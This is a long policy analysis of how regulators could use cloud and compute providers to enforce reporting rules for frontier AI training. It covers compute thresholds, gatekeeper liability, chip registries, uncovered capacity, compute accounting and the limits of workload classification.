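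There is good evidence that six firms meet the cluster threshold, and the likely total is perhaps a dozen. OpenAI and Anthropic are not included because they own very little hardware, although both use enough to exceed the training threshold. Interconnected's 2023 list was about as long but contained a different set of firms: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM, CoreWeave and Lambda Labs. It covered US cloud companies, so it left out Meta and xAI, which a threshold based on hardware would include.

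Every firm named in the table has far more than 750 chips. This means only that each could serve a customer large enough to matter under the remote-access rule.

The number of firms covered rises quickly as the threshold falls, though nobody has published a count. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. If owners outside the five hyperscalers still had 29 per cent of that, as they did at the end of 2025, they had almost 13 million. Dividing their total by the threshold gives an upper limit on how many of these owners could exceed it.

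| Threshold in H100 equivalents | Most firms that could exceed it, besides the five hyperscalers |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 |
| 38,000 | About 340 |
| 5,000 | About 2,600 |
| 750 | About 17,000 |

The real numbers must be far lower, because a few very large owners hold much of the total. But a threshold of a few thousand chips would still reach well beyond the hyperscalers, to neoclouds, laboratories and ordinary businesses with their own equipment. At 5,000 chips, a regulator would probably be supervising dozens of firms, and possibly hundreds. Firms close to that threshold would need nearly two years to complete a 10²⁶ run.

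### Landlords, owners, operators and resellers

The largest data centres are named after firms with different roles, which makes it hard to turn a list of sites into a list of responsible firms. Kiplinger's rankings for today and 2030 include Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, OpenAI Stargate New Mexico, QTS Cedar Rapids and DayOne Nusajaya. Microsoft rents out computing power, OpenAI develops models, and QTS and DayOne provide data centres for other companies' machines. A rule has to specify which of them is responsible for the computing done on the chips.

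**The landlord** supplies a building, power and cooling. QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, has a campus in Henrico County, Virginia, with 16 buildings and 921 megawatts of capacity. QTS does not disclose its tenants, but Cleanview read 774 county permits and found Meta named for five buildings and Microsoft for four. QTS also owns an 859-megawatt site in Fayetteville, Georgia, which it leases to Microsoft. The site appears to house the Fairwater cluster, the third largest in Kiplinger's ranking.

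A landlord of this kind knows its tenant and can measure the building's electricity use, so it can help a regulator check that the tenant has declared all its clusters. But it has no reason to know who Microsoft's customers are and can't vouch for them. Heim and colleagues define compute providers as firms that make computing resources available, which would leave out a pure landlord, although they also describe their focus as the entities that "own and operate" data centres. The remote-access rule seems to leave landlords out as well. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule's obligations fall on companies that supply the hardware and companies that possess it after export, such as data centre operators.

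The distinction between a data center's owner and its tenants matters more as leasing grows. By Cleanview's count, QTS has 3.3 gigawatts under construction, more than Microsoft. A regulator that searched for clusters by building owner would often find QTS rather than its tenants.

The owner of the chips is often, but not always, the right firm to ask. At the New Mexico site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Oracle can therefore tell a regulator that its customer is OpenAI. But if an investor owned chips and hired another company to run them, the investor might know little beyond the rent it received. The regulator would then need the operator, the firm that assigns machines to accounts and keeps them working. The operator can say which account used which chips and for how long, and can cut the account off.

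Even the operator may not know the real user if it rents capacity to a reseller, such as Microsoft when it rents out capacity from a neocloud. Heim and colleagues note that the rules the Commerce Department proposed under the 2023 order would have required foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers too. The 2026 rule counts access through an intermediary. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. It raises the possibility that an intermediary could train a model for a restricted company. The intermediary would then be the real user of the chips, and the restricted company would never log in to the data centre.

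Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes firms that sell access to a finished model, because those firms' customers can't choose what the hardware runs. The definition includes some cloud platforms that manage part of the software, provided the customer has enough freedom over what to run.

A developer using its own cluster has no outside customer. In 2023 Egan and Heim left open whether to include such companies. They thought it could be desirable for large technology firms to monitor their own use and keep records, and called for more research. A year later, Heim and colleagues favored including them, saying that a company should not escape its duties by calling its usage internal. That closes a loophole, but it means the developer reports on itself.

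The firm that has a contract with the final user is the sensible one to carry out customer checks, whether it is the owner, the operator or a reseller. Every other firm in the chain would have to be able to name that firm. The record-keeping that the 2026 rule expects of exporters is a step in this direction. This arrangement does not work for a developer with its own cluster, where the regulator would have to rely on audits or on outside evidence from landlords and chip suppliers.

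### How fixed thresholds age

The training threshold in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was meant to exempt existing models and cover their more powerful successors, according to Heim and colleagues. A fixed threshold can't keep doing this, and two trends undermine it in opposite ways.

Clusters are getting larger, so more firms pass the threshold. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues, which found that the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a cluster of 40,000 H100 equivalents grows to 100,000 in a year, and one of 6,400 does so in three. The computing that goes into frontier language models has grown even faster, at about five times a year since 2020, or 125-fold over three years. Developers have used more chips, run them for longer and bought faster ones.

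The cost of performing a fixed number of operations has also fallen. Heffernan reports Epoch AI's estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, the hardware for a run of 10²⁶ operations would get about a third cheaper each year.

Growth in the world's stock of AI chips may be slowing, but it remains fast. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports average growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep to that pace, growth in the total stock will eventually settle near 2.5 times a year, which would still increase it about tenfold in two and a half years.

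Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At eight months, the requirement falls by a factor of about 23 over three years. A model that initially took 38,000 H100s for 90 days would then take about 1,700 for the same period, with a range of about 260 to 6,400. The study measured how well models predict text, using models released up to 2023, and progress since then may have been faster or slower.

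Operations are also an imperfect measure of what hardware can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares raw computing capacity with the capacity to run AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps. In one year, raw capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 and agent capacity by a factor of 4.6. A given number of operations per second therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, but a threshold in operations or TPP would not reflect this increase.

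The usual remedy is to revise the threshold periodically. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess it in close consultation with industry as training becomes more efficient, and Heim and colleagues also call for constant re-evaluation. Interconnected, however, thought the right threshold would be difficult, if not impossible, to set because the target moves so fast.

Revising the thresholds is controversial because the regulator has to decide whether to raise or lower them. If it wants to keep supervising only the few largest operators, it should raise the cluster threshold as clusters grow. Multiplying the 2023 cluster threshold by 2.5 each year would have brought it to about 1.6 million H100s by late 2026, and even Colossus 2 would fall below it. If the regulator instead believes that a certain level of capability is dangerous whoever has it, it should lower the training threshold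 as algorithms improve.

I find the second aim more convincing for safety rules, because a model is no less dangerous after a rival builds a bigger one.

Heim and colleagues suggest making the reporting threshold easier to choose by also considering other signs of risk, such as the kind of training data, the model's design and how widely its developer deploys it. They also see some use in monitoring customers below the threshold to spot those who split a large job between providers.

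Tracking capability would be expensive, however. With a halving time of eight months, the regulator would have to cut the training threshold by almost two-thirds every year. Within three years the rule would cover providers with fewer than 2,000 chips, of which there could be hundreds.

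## Why a small number of providers makes reporting rules easier to enforce

A threshold at the scale of the largest clusters covers perhaps a dozen firms, while one at a few thousand chips could cover hundreds. Supervising a dozen firms is less work for several reasons, some of which depend on the providers being large as well as few.

### Inspections and penalties

Suppose a regulator supervises N firms and can carry out A inspections a year. If it chooses firms at random, each firm's chance of being inspected that year is at most A/N, or 1 if A exceeds N. With 20 inspections, the regulator could visit each of 15 firms and return to five of them. If it supervised 1,500 firms, each would have a 1.3 per cent chance of inspection, or one visit every 75 years on average.

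Inspectors also miss things. A penalty deters a firm when

p × q × F > G

where p is the chance of an inspection, q is the probability that an inspection finds the breach, F is the penalty and G is what the firm gains by breaking the rule. Say the gain is $10 million and an inspection finds half of all breaches. With 15 firms, any penalty above $20 million is enough. With 1,500 firms, the penalty has to exceed $1.5 billion.

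Enormous fines can only partly make up for rare inspections, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. To a company worth $200 million, a fine of $1.5 billion is no worse than one of $200 million. Zi (2020), in *Comparative Perspectives on Gatekeeper Regulation under Chinese Securities Law*, adds that each further increase in a penalty deters less than the one before, and that a penalty large enough to bankrupt a company also hurts everyone who relies on it. Becker (2012), in *What More Can Be Done?*, similarly argues that some people have little to lose from any action the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can take against them, since it cannot bring criminal cases.

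The example overstates the benefit of concentration in one respect, because a hyperscaler takes far longer to inspect than a small firm. If each inspection covered one site, 20 inspections would reach about a quarter of the 76 very large operating data centres that Epoch AI tracks. Inspectors could cover many sites at once by using a company's central billing records, but they would have to trust that the records were accurate.

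A provider may also have less to gain from a violation than the developer does. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers, third parties in a position to prevent misconduct, usually don't profit from it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 82 million chip-hours on H100s. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, the provider would take in $164 million. If a quarter of that were profit, it would lose about $41 million by losing the customer. The developer might hope to earn many times that from the model. A penalty too small to deter the developer could therefore deter the provider, unless the provider owns part of the developer or depends on it for years of future business.

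### Comparing records

A regulator that has both developers' reports and their compute providers' records can compare them to decide which developers to inspect, instead of choosing at random. For example, it could inspect a developer that reported no large training run but whose provider's records show that it used 40,000 chips for three months.

Comparing a developer's report with its compute provider's report exposes a false one only if the two companies haven't agreed to tell the same false story. The developer pays the provider and can ask it to keep quiet, so their reports aren't independent. If they were, and each company filed a false report one time in ten, both would do so only one time in a hundred.

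A provider could also hide a customer by hiding the chips. To catch this, the regulator would compare the chips a provider declares with the chips sellers report delivering. Sastry and colleagues describe a registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and which auditors would use to detect diverted chips and establish who was liable. Manufacturers could put a unique physical identifier on each chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would track chips from the factory until their destruction, with random audits added later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have inspectors compare the registry with factories' output logs, customs and shipping papers, and large cloud users' data on what they bought and deployed.

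The accounting is simple. The number of chips delivered to a provider, minus those resold or scrapped, should equal the number in service. If sellers report delivering 50,000 chips to a provider, and the provider declares 42,000 in service, 3,000 resold and 2,000 scrapped, then 3,000 are unaccounted for. That is about four times the threshold for the 2026 remote-access rule.

Few companies sell AI chips, so a registry of sales would need reports from only a few of them. Nvidia's records would cover most of the world's AI computing power. For Google's own TPUs, the regulator would need records from Broadcom or from the factories. A registry of where the chips are would be a bigger job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates registries of chip owners and locations, and of data centres, as highly feasible within a year. But it suggests registering every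 data centre that draws more than a megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, and there are thousands or tens of thousands of data centres that large. The rating seems fair for setting up the registry, but making sure that thousands of owners keep their entries truthful would take longer.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The bill would allow site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a signal the chip sends when it connects (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). Chip makers would also have to share credible information about diverted chips (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which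 Congress still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

People disagree about whether chip makers can verify where their chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Infobae reports that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia already sells a tool that can show customers which country their chips are in. Verified locations would help a regulator find chips missing from the registry, but would not show who is using them.

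### Finding the few large customers

Few of a provider's customers matter to a regulator of frontier AI. Suppose 15 providers each have 10,000 customers for AI chips, and 30 of those 150,000 customers use enough chips to train a frontier model. Without the providers' help, the regulator would have to search through all 150,000 to find the 30. The providers can sort their billing records by size and give the regulator a list of a few dozen.

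Financial regulators rely on private firms for the same reason. Zi reports that about 700 Chinese companies were waiting to list their shares in 2016, and that listing on the main board took an average of 862 days, even though banks, accountants and lawyers vetted the applicants first. Zi expects the process would stop if officials had to examine every company from scratch.

Concentration makes reporting rules easier to enforce because a large provider can see the whole of a large job. A customer using 40,000 chips at one provider stands out, assuming the provider measures use accurately. If every provider had only 1,000 chips, the same customer would be spread across 40 separate accounts, and none of them would stand out.

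### What a large provider can lose

Penalties are more effective against large providers than small ones, even when inspections are equally likely. A hyperscaler can pay a billion-dollar fine, and it can't escape one by closing down and reopening under another name, as a small reseller might.

Losing a licence could be worse than a fine, but only where the law requires a licence. Heim and colleagues point out that a US company can't take federally insured deposits without a charter, and suggest that chartering or registration could also help enforce security rules for compute providers. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with each chip checking its licence before connecting. The US government can already threaten foreign data centres with a similar penalty, because it can refuse to let them have more chips.

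### Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper

Legal scholars have worked for decades on when to make one party police another. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thinks such liability makes sense:

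1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter it.
2. The gatekeeper's private incentives to prevent it are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers the market offers.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counts the costs to innocent customers.

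Compute providers clearly meet the condition about penalties when the developer is foreign, because a regulator may have no power to fine it. The case is weaker for a rich domestic developer, which has plenty to lose, and there the regulator's difficulty is finding out about the breach. The condition about weak private incentives is easier to meet. Providers want to know that a customer can pay, but they gain nothing by reporting the customer's training runs to the government and may lose the customer if they do. Detection costs depend on what the law requires. Providers already count chip-hours, but finding out what a customer is training would cost more.

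Enforcement through gatekeepers depends most on wrongdoers being unable to find a more lenient one. Concentration should help because it leaves fewer places to look, but it was not enough in the audit industry Zi describes. Five accounting firms held 90 per cent of the US audit market before the collapse of the energy company Enron, and they still competed by lowering their standards. By 2002 more than 70 per cent of their revenue came from services other than audits, often sold to the companies they audited. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists financial dependence on clients among the well-recognised flaws of this kind of liability. A cloud company that sells a developer storage, software and chips is in much the same position as those auditors. Five providers could easily compete by asking customers fewer questions, unless the law sets the same minimum checks for all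 of them.

Kraakman also distinguishes roles a gatekeeper can take. In Zittrain's summary, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with customers who fail a simple test, and a chaperone monitors and influences a client through a long and close relationship. Compute providers seem well suited to reporting a customer's chip-hours, as a whistleblower would, and to cutting off a customer who hasn't proved its identity, as a bouncer would. Judging whether a customer's training run is dangerous is closer to a chaperone's job, and a company that rents out hardware knows much less about a client's business than the client's accountant does.

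The wording of the duty also matters, because gatekeepers may prefer not to know what their users are doing. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' messages because it had tried to screen out objectionable ones. Four years earlier, CompuServe had escaped liability because a court believed, wrongly according to Zittrain, that it could not screen what users uploaded. The Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might respond by screening less. A rule that punishes compute providers only for failing to report what they know would similarly tempt them to check less. It would be safer to require certain checks and punish providers that skip them.

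Several firms, such as a landlord, the owner of the chips and a reseller, may also share one customer. Zi describes underwriters, lawyers and accountants blaming one another when a share offering proves fraudulent, and proposes making the underwriter pay first and then sue the others for their portions of the damages. The equivalent here would be to first hold responsible the firm that contracts with the customer. That firm would then have a good reason to write reporting duties into its contracts with the others.

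*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) treats regulation as a relationship among a regulator, an intermediary and a target. The intermediary supplies something the regulator lacks, which can be operational capacity (including access to the target), expertise, independence or legitimacy. Compute providers have the access and the expertise, but they aren't very independent because the developers they would monitor pay them. Their legitimacy would vary by country, since a foreign government might reasonably object to an American company monitoring its developers for the US government.

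### Lessons from bank reporting

Banks are the closest precedent for judging whether gatekeepers can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. The penalty against the Bank of Boston got other banks to report, but penalties can also make gatekeepers report too much.

A hypothetical bank must report suspicious transactions. Filing a report costs $100, and failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal costs $500,000. If regulators always discovered the omission, the bank would save money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being criminal. It would report customers it was 99.9 per cent sure were innocent, and the authorities would have to find the guilty ones among them. Raising the penalty to $5 million would lower that threshold to 1 in 50,000. Zittrain cites a related argument by Hamdani that making online intermediaries strictly liable for their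 users' conduct would deter too much.

The rule that the Bank of Boston broke required reports of transactions above a fixed amount, which left little to the bank's judgement. A compute threshold works the same way. Providers would have little reason to send extra reports if the duty depended only on measured chip-hours, but a duty to report "suspicious" customers could produce many. Egan and Heim propose that providers report customers that match high-risk profiles specified by the government. Providers would then have less to guess about, if the profiles are precise.

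The $40.7 billion compliance estimate that Egan and Heim cite covers all work against financial crime, not just reporting, and a few cloud companies would be unlikely to face a similar bill. As in finance, though, part of the cost is probably the same for every firm, whatever its size. Suppose a compliance programme costs each firm $5 million a year. Fifteen firms would spend $75 million, and 1,500 firms would spend $7.5 billion. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a provider with 750 chips takes in about $13 million a year and would spend 38 per cent of its revenue on the programme. A provider renting out a million chips would spend 0.03 per cent.

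Rules of this kind may therefore push small providers out and make the market more concentrated. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their scheme would apply only to providers with large AI infrastructure and to customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Their expectation is reasonable at that threshold, but not for a rule that applied the same duties at 750 chips.

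### Uncovered capacity

A developer can avoid reporting if just one provider outside the rule has enough chips and will supply them. Kraakman's condition about lenient alternatives suggests judging enforceability by whether such a provider exists. Supporters of regulating through compute providers often cite a different measure, the share of the world's AI chips that a few firms own.

A reporting rule can work if no single developer could obtain enough chips outside it to carry out the regulated activity. Average coverage isn't enough to determine this, because it measures the total uncovered capacity but not how those chips are grouped or whether anyone can rent them.

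Take the July 2026 world total of 44 million H100 equivalents, and a run of 10²⁶ operations on 38,000 H100s for 90 days.

| Coverage | Uncovered chips | How their owners hold them | Could a developer avoid reporting the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.2 million | One cloud company rents out a cluster of 100,000 | Yes, in 34 days |
| 80% | 8.8 million | No owner has more than 5,000 | Only by taking nearly two years or combining owners |
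| 80% | 8.8 million | Large clusters, but owners need them all for other work | Not unless an owner makes room |

At 95 per cent coverage, the uncovered chips would be enough for 57 such runs at once, and a single cloud company could defeat the rule. At 80 per cent, four times as many chips are uncovered, but the rule could still work if developers can't easily combine many small clusters. A gap that is harmless under one rule may undermine another. For example, a block of 5,000 chips is too small for a quick frontier run but more than six times what a foreign customer needs to pass the remote-access threshold.

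Price also affects whether an uncovered provider is a practical alternative. If a covered provider charged $2 an hour and an uncovered one charged 50 per cent more, the training run would cost an extra $82 million. A developer would probably not pay that much just to avoid paperwork, but it might if it expected a regulator to stop its project.

A rule that applied only to the five hyperscalers would cover about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but it would fail because SpaceX, which it would not cover, could complete a training run of the size the rule targets at Colossus 2 in days. Adding Colossus 2 would raise coverage by only 2.5 percentage points, but it would bring the largest known uncovered cluster under the rule. A regulator extending the rule to more firms should generally start with the owners of the largest uncovered clusters, even if a group of smaller firms has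 more chips in total.

Coverage that is adequate now may not stay adequate. If world capacity tripled and coverage remained at 95 per cent, the number of uncovered chips would grow from 2.2 million to 6.6 million.

Zittrain's history describes a rule that failed because people could switch to alternatives it didn't cover. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software people used to share copyrighted music and films. Zittrain finds that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software, because newer programs worked without a central company that a court could shut down. Compute is easier to regulate in this respect, because anyone can copy a program for free, while a new cluster of 100,000 chips requires billions of dollars, a great deal of electricity and a willing chip seller.

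### Risks of relying on a few firms

A regulator that depends on a few large companies may end up serving them. Abbott and colleagues call this capture, where one party in a regulatory system dominates another. They point out that an intermediary can capture the regulator, just as the target of regulation can, because it often understands the subject better than the regulator does and advises on changes to the rules. Compute providers could use that influence to ask for checks that they already perform and smaller rivals can't afford. The regulator might not resist much, since a concentrated market makes its work easier. In 2024, competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining the industry because they saw concentration as a possible problem.

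The best recent evidence of such influence comes from the chip designer Nvidia. In 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed an earlier chip bill from the annual defence package, according to Eastland. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, who had resigned 11 days earlier, after President Trump lobbied the board directly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A government that close to a company may struggle to police it. But Nvidia's influence has limits, since congressional leaders agreed a few weeks later to put three bills against its interests into the new defence package.

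Concentration can also weaken a gatekeeper's concern for its reputation because, Zi argues, clients of a dominant firm have few others to choose from. A hyperscaler that lied to a regulator might therefore be less likely to lose its customers than a neocloud that did the same.

More seriously, a regulator may be unable to punish a provider that hospitals, banks and the government rely on. Suspending the provider would hurt the public more than the breach did, and the provider knows this. In the earlier example, 15 firms faced certain inspection, and a penalty above $20 million was enough to deter them. If there is only a 1 in 50 chance that the regulator will impose it, the penalty must exceed $1 billion, and most of the advantage over supervising 1,500 firms is lost. Smaller penalties that the regulator is willing to use would deter better, such as fining the provider a share of its AI revenue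 or barring it from taking new customers above the threshold.

Finally, each false report hides more chips when there are fewer providers. If five equal providers owned all the world's AI chips and one filed false reports, the regulator would lose track of 8.8 million chips. With 1,500 equal providers, it would lose track of only about 29,000. The uncovered-capacity test weakens this argument for dispersal. Suppose each provider has a 5 per cent chance of misreporting, independently of the others. Among five providers, the chance that at least one misreports is 23 per cent. Among 1,500, at least one almost certainly would, and the expected number is 75. Each of those 75 would have enough chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under four months.

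The comparison assumes that large and small providers are equally honest, but either group could be more honest than the other. A compute provider can also be a suspect. Infobae reports that US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, over the alleged smuggling of chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control law. A chip registry could help to find chips that a provider had secretly passed on, but it wouldn't help much if the provider kept its chips in place and lied about who was using them.

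## What a compute provider can see and report

A compute provider can report almost exactly how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it usually doesn't know which model the customer trained on them or what data went into it. The largest providers also sell services that prevent their own staff from finding this out.

### Securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers and treat reporting to the government as a separate duty.

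The first role is security. Providers already guard their buildings, update the chips' built-in software and run firewalls, while customers look after their own programs and staff. Heim and colleagues think these measures are enough to stop most opportunistic thieves from stealing a model if the customer does its part, but almost certainly not enough to stop hackers working for a state. This security work doesn't require providers to tell the government anything about their customers.

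Record keeping means storing data on who used which machines and when. The provider doesn't have to analyse the data, which may go unread until an AI system causes harm and investigators want to know who built it.

Verification takes more effort, because the provider compares a customer's declaration with data from its machines. For example, a customer that has used a lot of computing power might declare that it trained several small models, which would not be reportable. The provider would then check whether the customer's pattern of use fits that account. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the rest.

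Enforcement means refusing, slowing or cutting off access. A provider could, for example, withhold chips until a developer proves it has notified the government of a training run. It may also act on evidence from elsewhere, such as a law enforcement agency. Providers can close an account today, but they generally can't block a particular model, because they would have to inspect the customer's code to recognise it.

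Reporting can be combined with any of these roles or required on its own. A law might require providers to keep records and hand them over only under a warrant, or it might require them to notify the government of every large training run. The first option gives the government less information, but a regulator needs a reason to seek a warrant, and the original problem was that nobody outside the company would suspect an unreported run. Requiring providers to report a few basic facts about their largest customers would address that problem better than requiring them to keep more records that nobody reads.

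### From customer names to code

Heim and colleagues used providers' privacy policies and interviews to sort the available data into five categories. The table summarizes their findings from early 2024.

| Data | Do providers already collect it? | How reliable is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity: names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Weak, because customers can fake much of it |
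| Chips and hours billed | Yes | Very strong, because customers can hardly alter it |
| Power use and network traffic across the cluster | Yes | Fairly strong |
| Chip and memory utilisation inside each server | Some do | Fairly strong where the provider has access |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

A customer's identity is the simplest information for a provider to collect, but also the least reliable. Anyone can open an account in the name of a shell company, so Egan and Heim suggest that providers ask for proof of incorporation and a list of directors, then check them against government registries. They use the US Treasury's definition of an owner, which includes anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. For a few very large customers, a provider could also commission an intelligence report,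 as banks sometimes do. Forgery may be getting easier, though. Heim and colleagues mention a website that claims to produce fake identity documents with neural networks, and the same technique might produce fake company papers.

Billing data is much harder for a customer to falsify because the provider assigns the machines. It charges for some by the second or hour and reserves others for days or months. The order also specifies the chip type and how the chips are networked, which gives a first hint of their purpose. A customer that wants tens of thousands of chips on one fast network is more likely than most to be planning a large training run.

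Network traffic shows which machines are working together, even if the provider doesn't know what they are computing. Power use shows roughly how busy they are. A busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the number of calculations, so the provider can't convert one directly into the other.

Counters inside the chips can record calculations directly and separate them by numerical precision. This helps to distinguish AI from most scientific simulation, since AI tends to use lower precision. Watching an individual customer this closely is unusual, and Heim and colleagues say a provider's terms of service would have to explain it. Providers may have no access to the counters when they rent out "bare metal", servers on which the customer controls all the software, but they still control the network.

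Providers see very little at the finest level of detail. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) finds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data, and that Amazon and Microsoft let them keep the keys to themselves.

Customers can disguise what kind of work they are running, though this usually makes it less efficient. The ratings in the table also depend on the provider being honest.

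### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. The basic formula is:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Take a customer that rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.184 × 10⁶ seconds. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, the customer could perform

50,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 5.184 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The total is 8.7 × 10²⁵ at the 34 per cent utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume, and just over 10²⁶ at 40 per cent. Whether this customer crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ therefore depends on its utilisation, which doesn't appear on its bill.

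A rule could fix the utilisation that every provider must assume, which would be simple but sometimes wrong, or it could require providers to measure utilisation. Heim and colleagues call an estimate from billing data "theoretical" and one from hardware measurements "empirical". Providers could sensibly calculate the full-speed figure for every customer first, because it needs only billing data, and then measure utilisation only for customers whose figure is over the threshold. The full-speed figure has to use the fastest number format that the rule counts, so this customer's maximum would double if the rule counted 8-bit operations.

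A customer's total number of operations is an upper limit for any single task, because it is the sum of all the customer's tasks. Suppose measurements show that a customer ran its chips at 40 per cent utilisation and performed 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations, with 60 per cent going to its main training run, 25 per cent to experiments and 15 per cent to serving users. The total is over the threshold, but the training run used only about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Counters inside the chips couldn't show this breakdown by themselves, because they record the number of operations but not which task each one belonged to.

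If a customer's total compute use on a provider's chips is below the threshold, no single task on those chips can have crossed it. A total above the threshold is much less informative, but it gives the provider a reason to ask questions.

The limit becomes less useful the longer a customer stays. A company with 5,000 H100s would eventually reach 10²⁶ operations through ordinary work, and it would look like a frontier developer even if it had never trained a large model. Counting only the most recent 90 days would prevent that false alarm but would miss part of any run that lasted longer. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of use as well as the total, which in this case would show that the company never had enough chips at one time for a quick frontier run.

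### Workload classification

When a customer's total exceeds the threshold, the provider needs some idea of what the customer was doing. Workload classification means inferring the type of task from outward signs, without reading the code or data. The provider might want to distinguish AI from graphics or scientific computing, and training a model from running a finished one (inference).

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the internet. Inference tends to be more variable. A provider could tell the two apart using rules based on these signs or a machine-learning classifier trained on examples.

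The best-known test of the second approach used a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) released the cluster's monitoring logs, partly to help operators detect policy violations. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) then used 3,430 jobs that researchers had run and labelled by hand. The jobs covered 26 variants of ten model architectures, including image recognisers, language models and networks that process graphs.

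Tang and colleagues gave their classifiers one minute of readings from each chip. Seven sensors recorded chip and memory utilisation, free and used memory, two temperatures and power draw about nine times a second. The most successful method condensed those 3,780 readings into 28 numbers describing how the sensors varied together, then combined the predictions of many decision trees to identify the variant. It was right 93 per cent of the time when the minute came from the middle of a job, but 82 per cent when it came from the start. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs may look alike early on because all are still loading data. Heim and colleagues report that later work by Weiss and others on the same data reached 95 per cent.

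The 95 per cent figure is impressive for a minute of temperature and power readings, but the labelled jobs were all AI training jobs, so the classifiers learned only to tell one kind of network from another. The figure doesn't show whether they could tell training from inference, or AI from a weather simulation, which are the distinctions a regulator would care about. These distinctions might be easier to make, since two image recognisers in training probably resemble each other more than either resembles a chatbot serving customers.

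There are other reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to a commercial cluster. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers who generate their own examples tend to use standard software and data, and that real providers have a wider range of hardware and job sizes. The MIT system had 448 older GPUs, less than a hundredth of the number our example customer rents. One job could also produce readings from several GPUs, and if those readings ended up in both the training and the test data, the test was easier than classifying an unfamiliar job.

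#### Why size has to come first

Even a classifier that really was 95 per cent accurate would be nearly useless if a provider applied it to every customer. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tasks are reportable, and the classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of tasks of either kind:

reportable tasks it flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

other tasks it flags: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Only about one alarm in 54 would be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when reportable tasks are this rare, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

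Suppose the provider first uses compute accounting to discard every task too small to be reportable, leaving 40 tasks, including all 10 reportable ones. The classifier would raise about 11 alarms, of which 1.5 would be false. Classification is therefore practical only as a second step, after this filtering. Filtering doesn't reduce missed cases, and the classifier would still overlook an average of one reportable task in 20.

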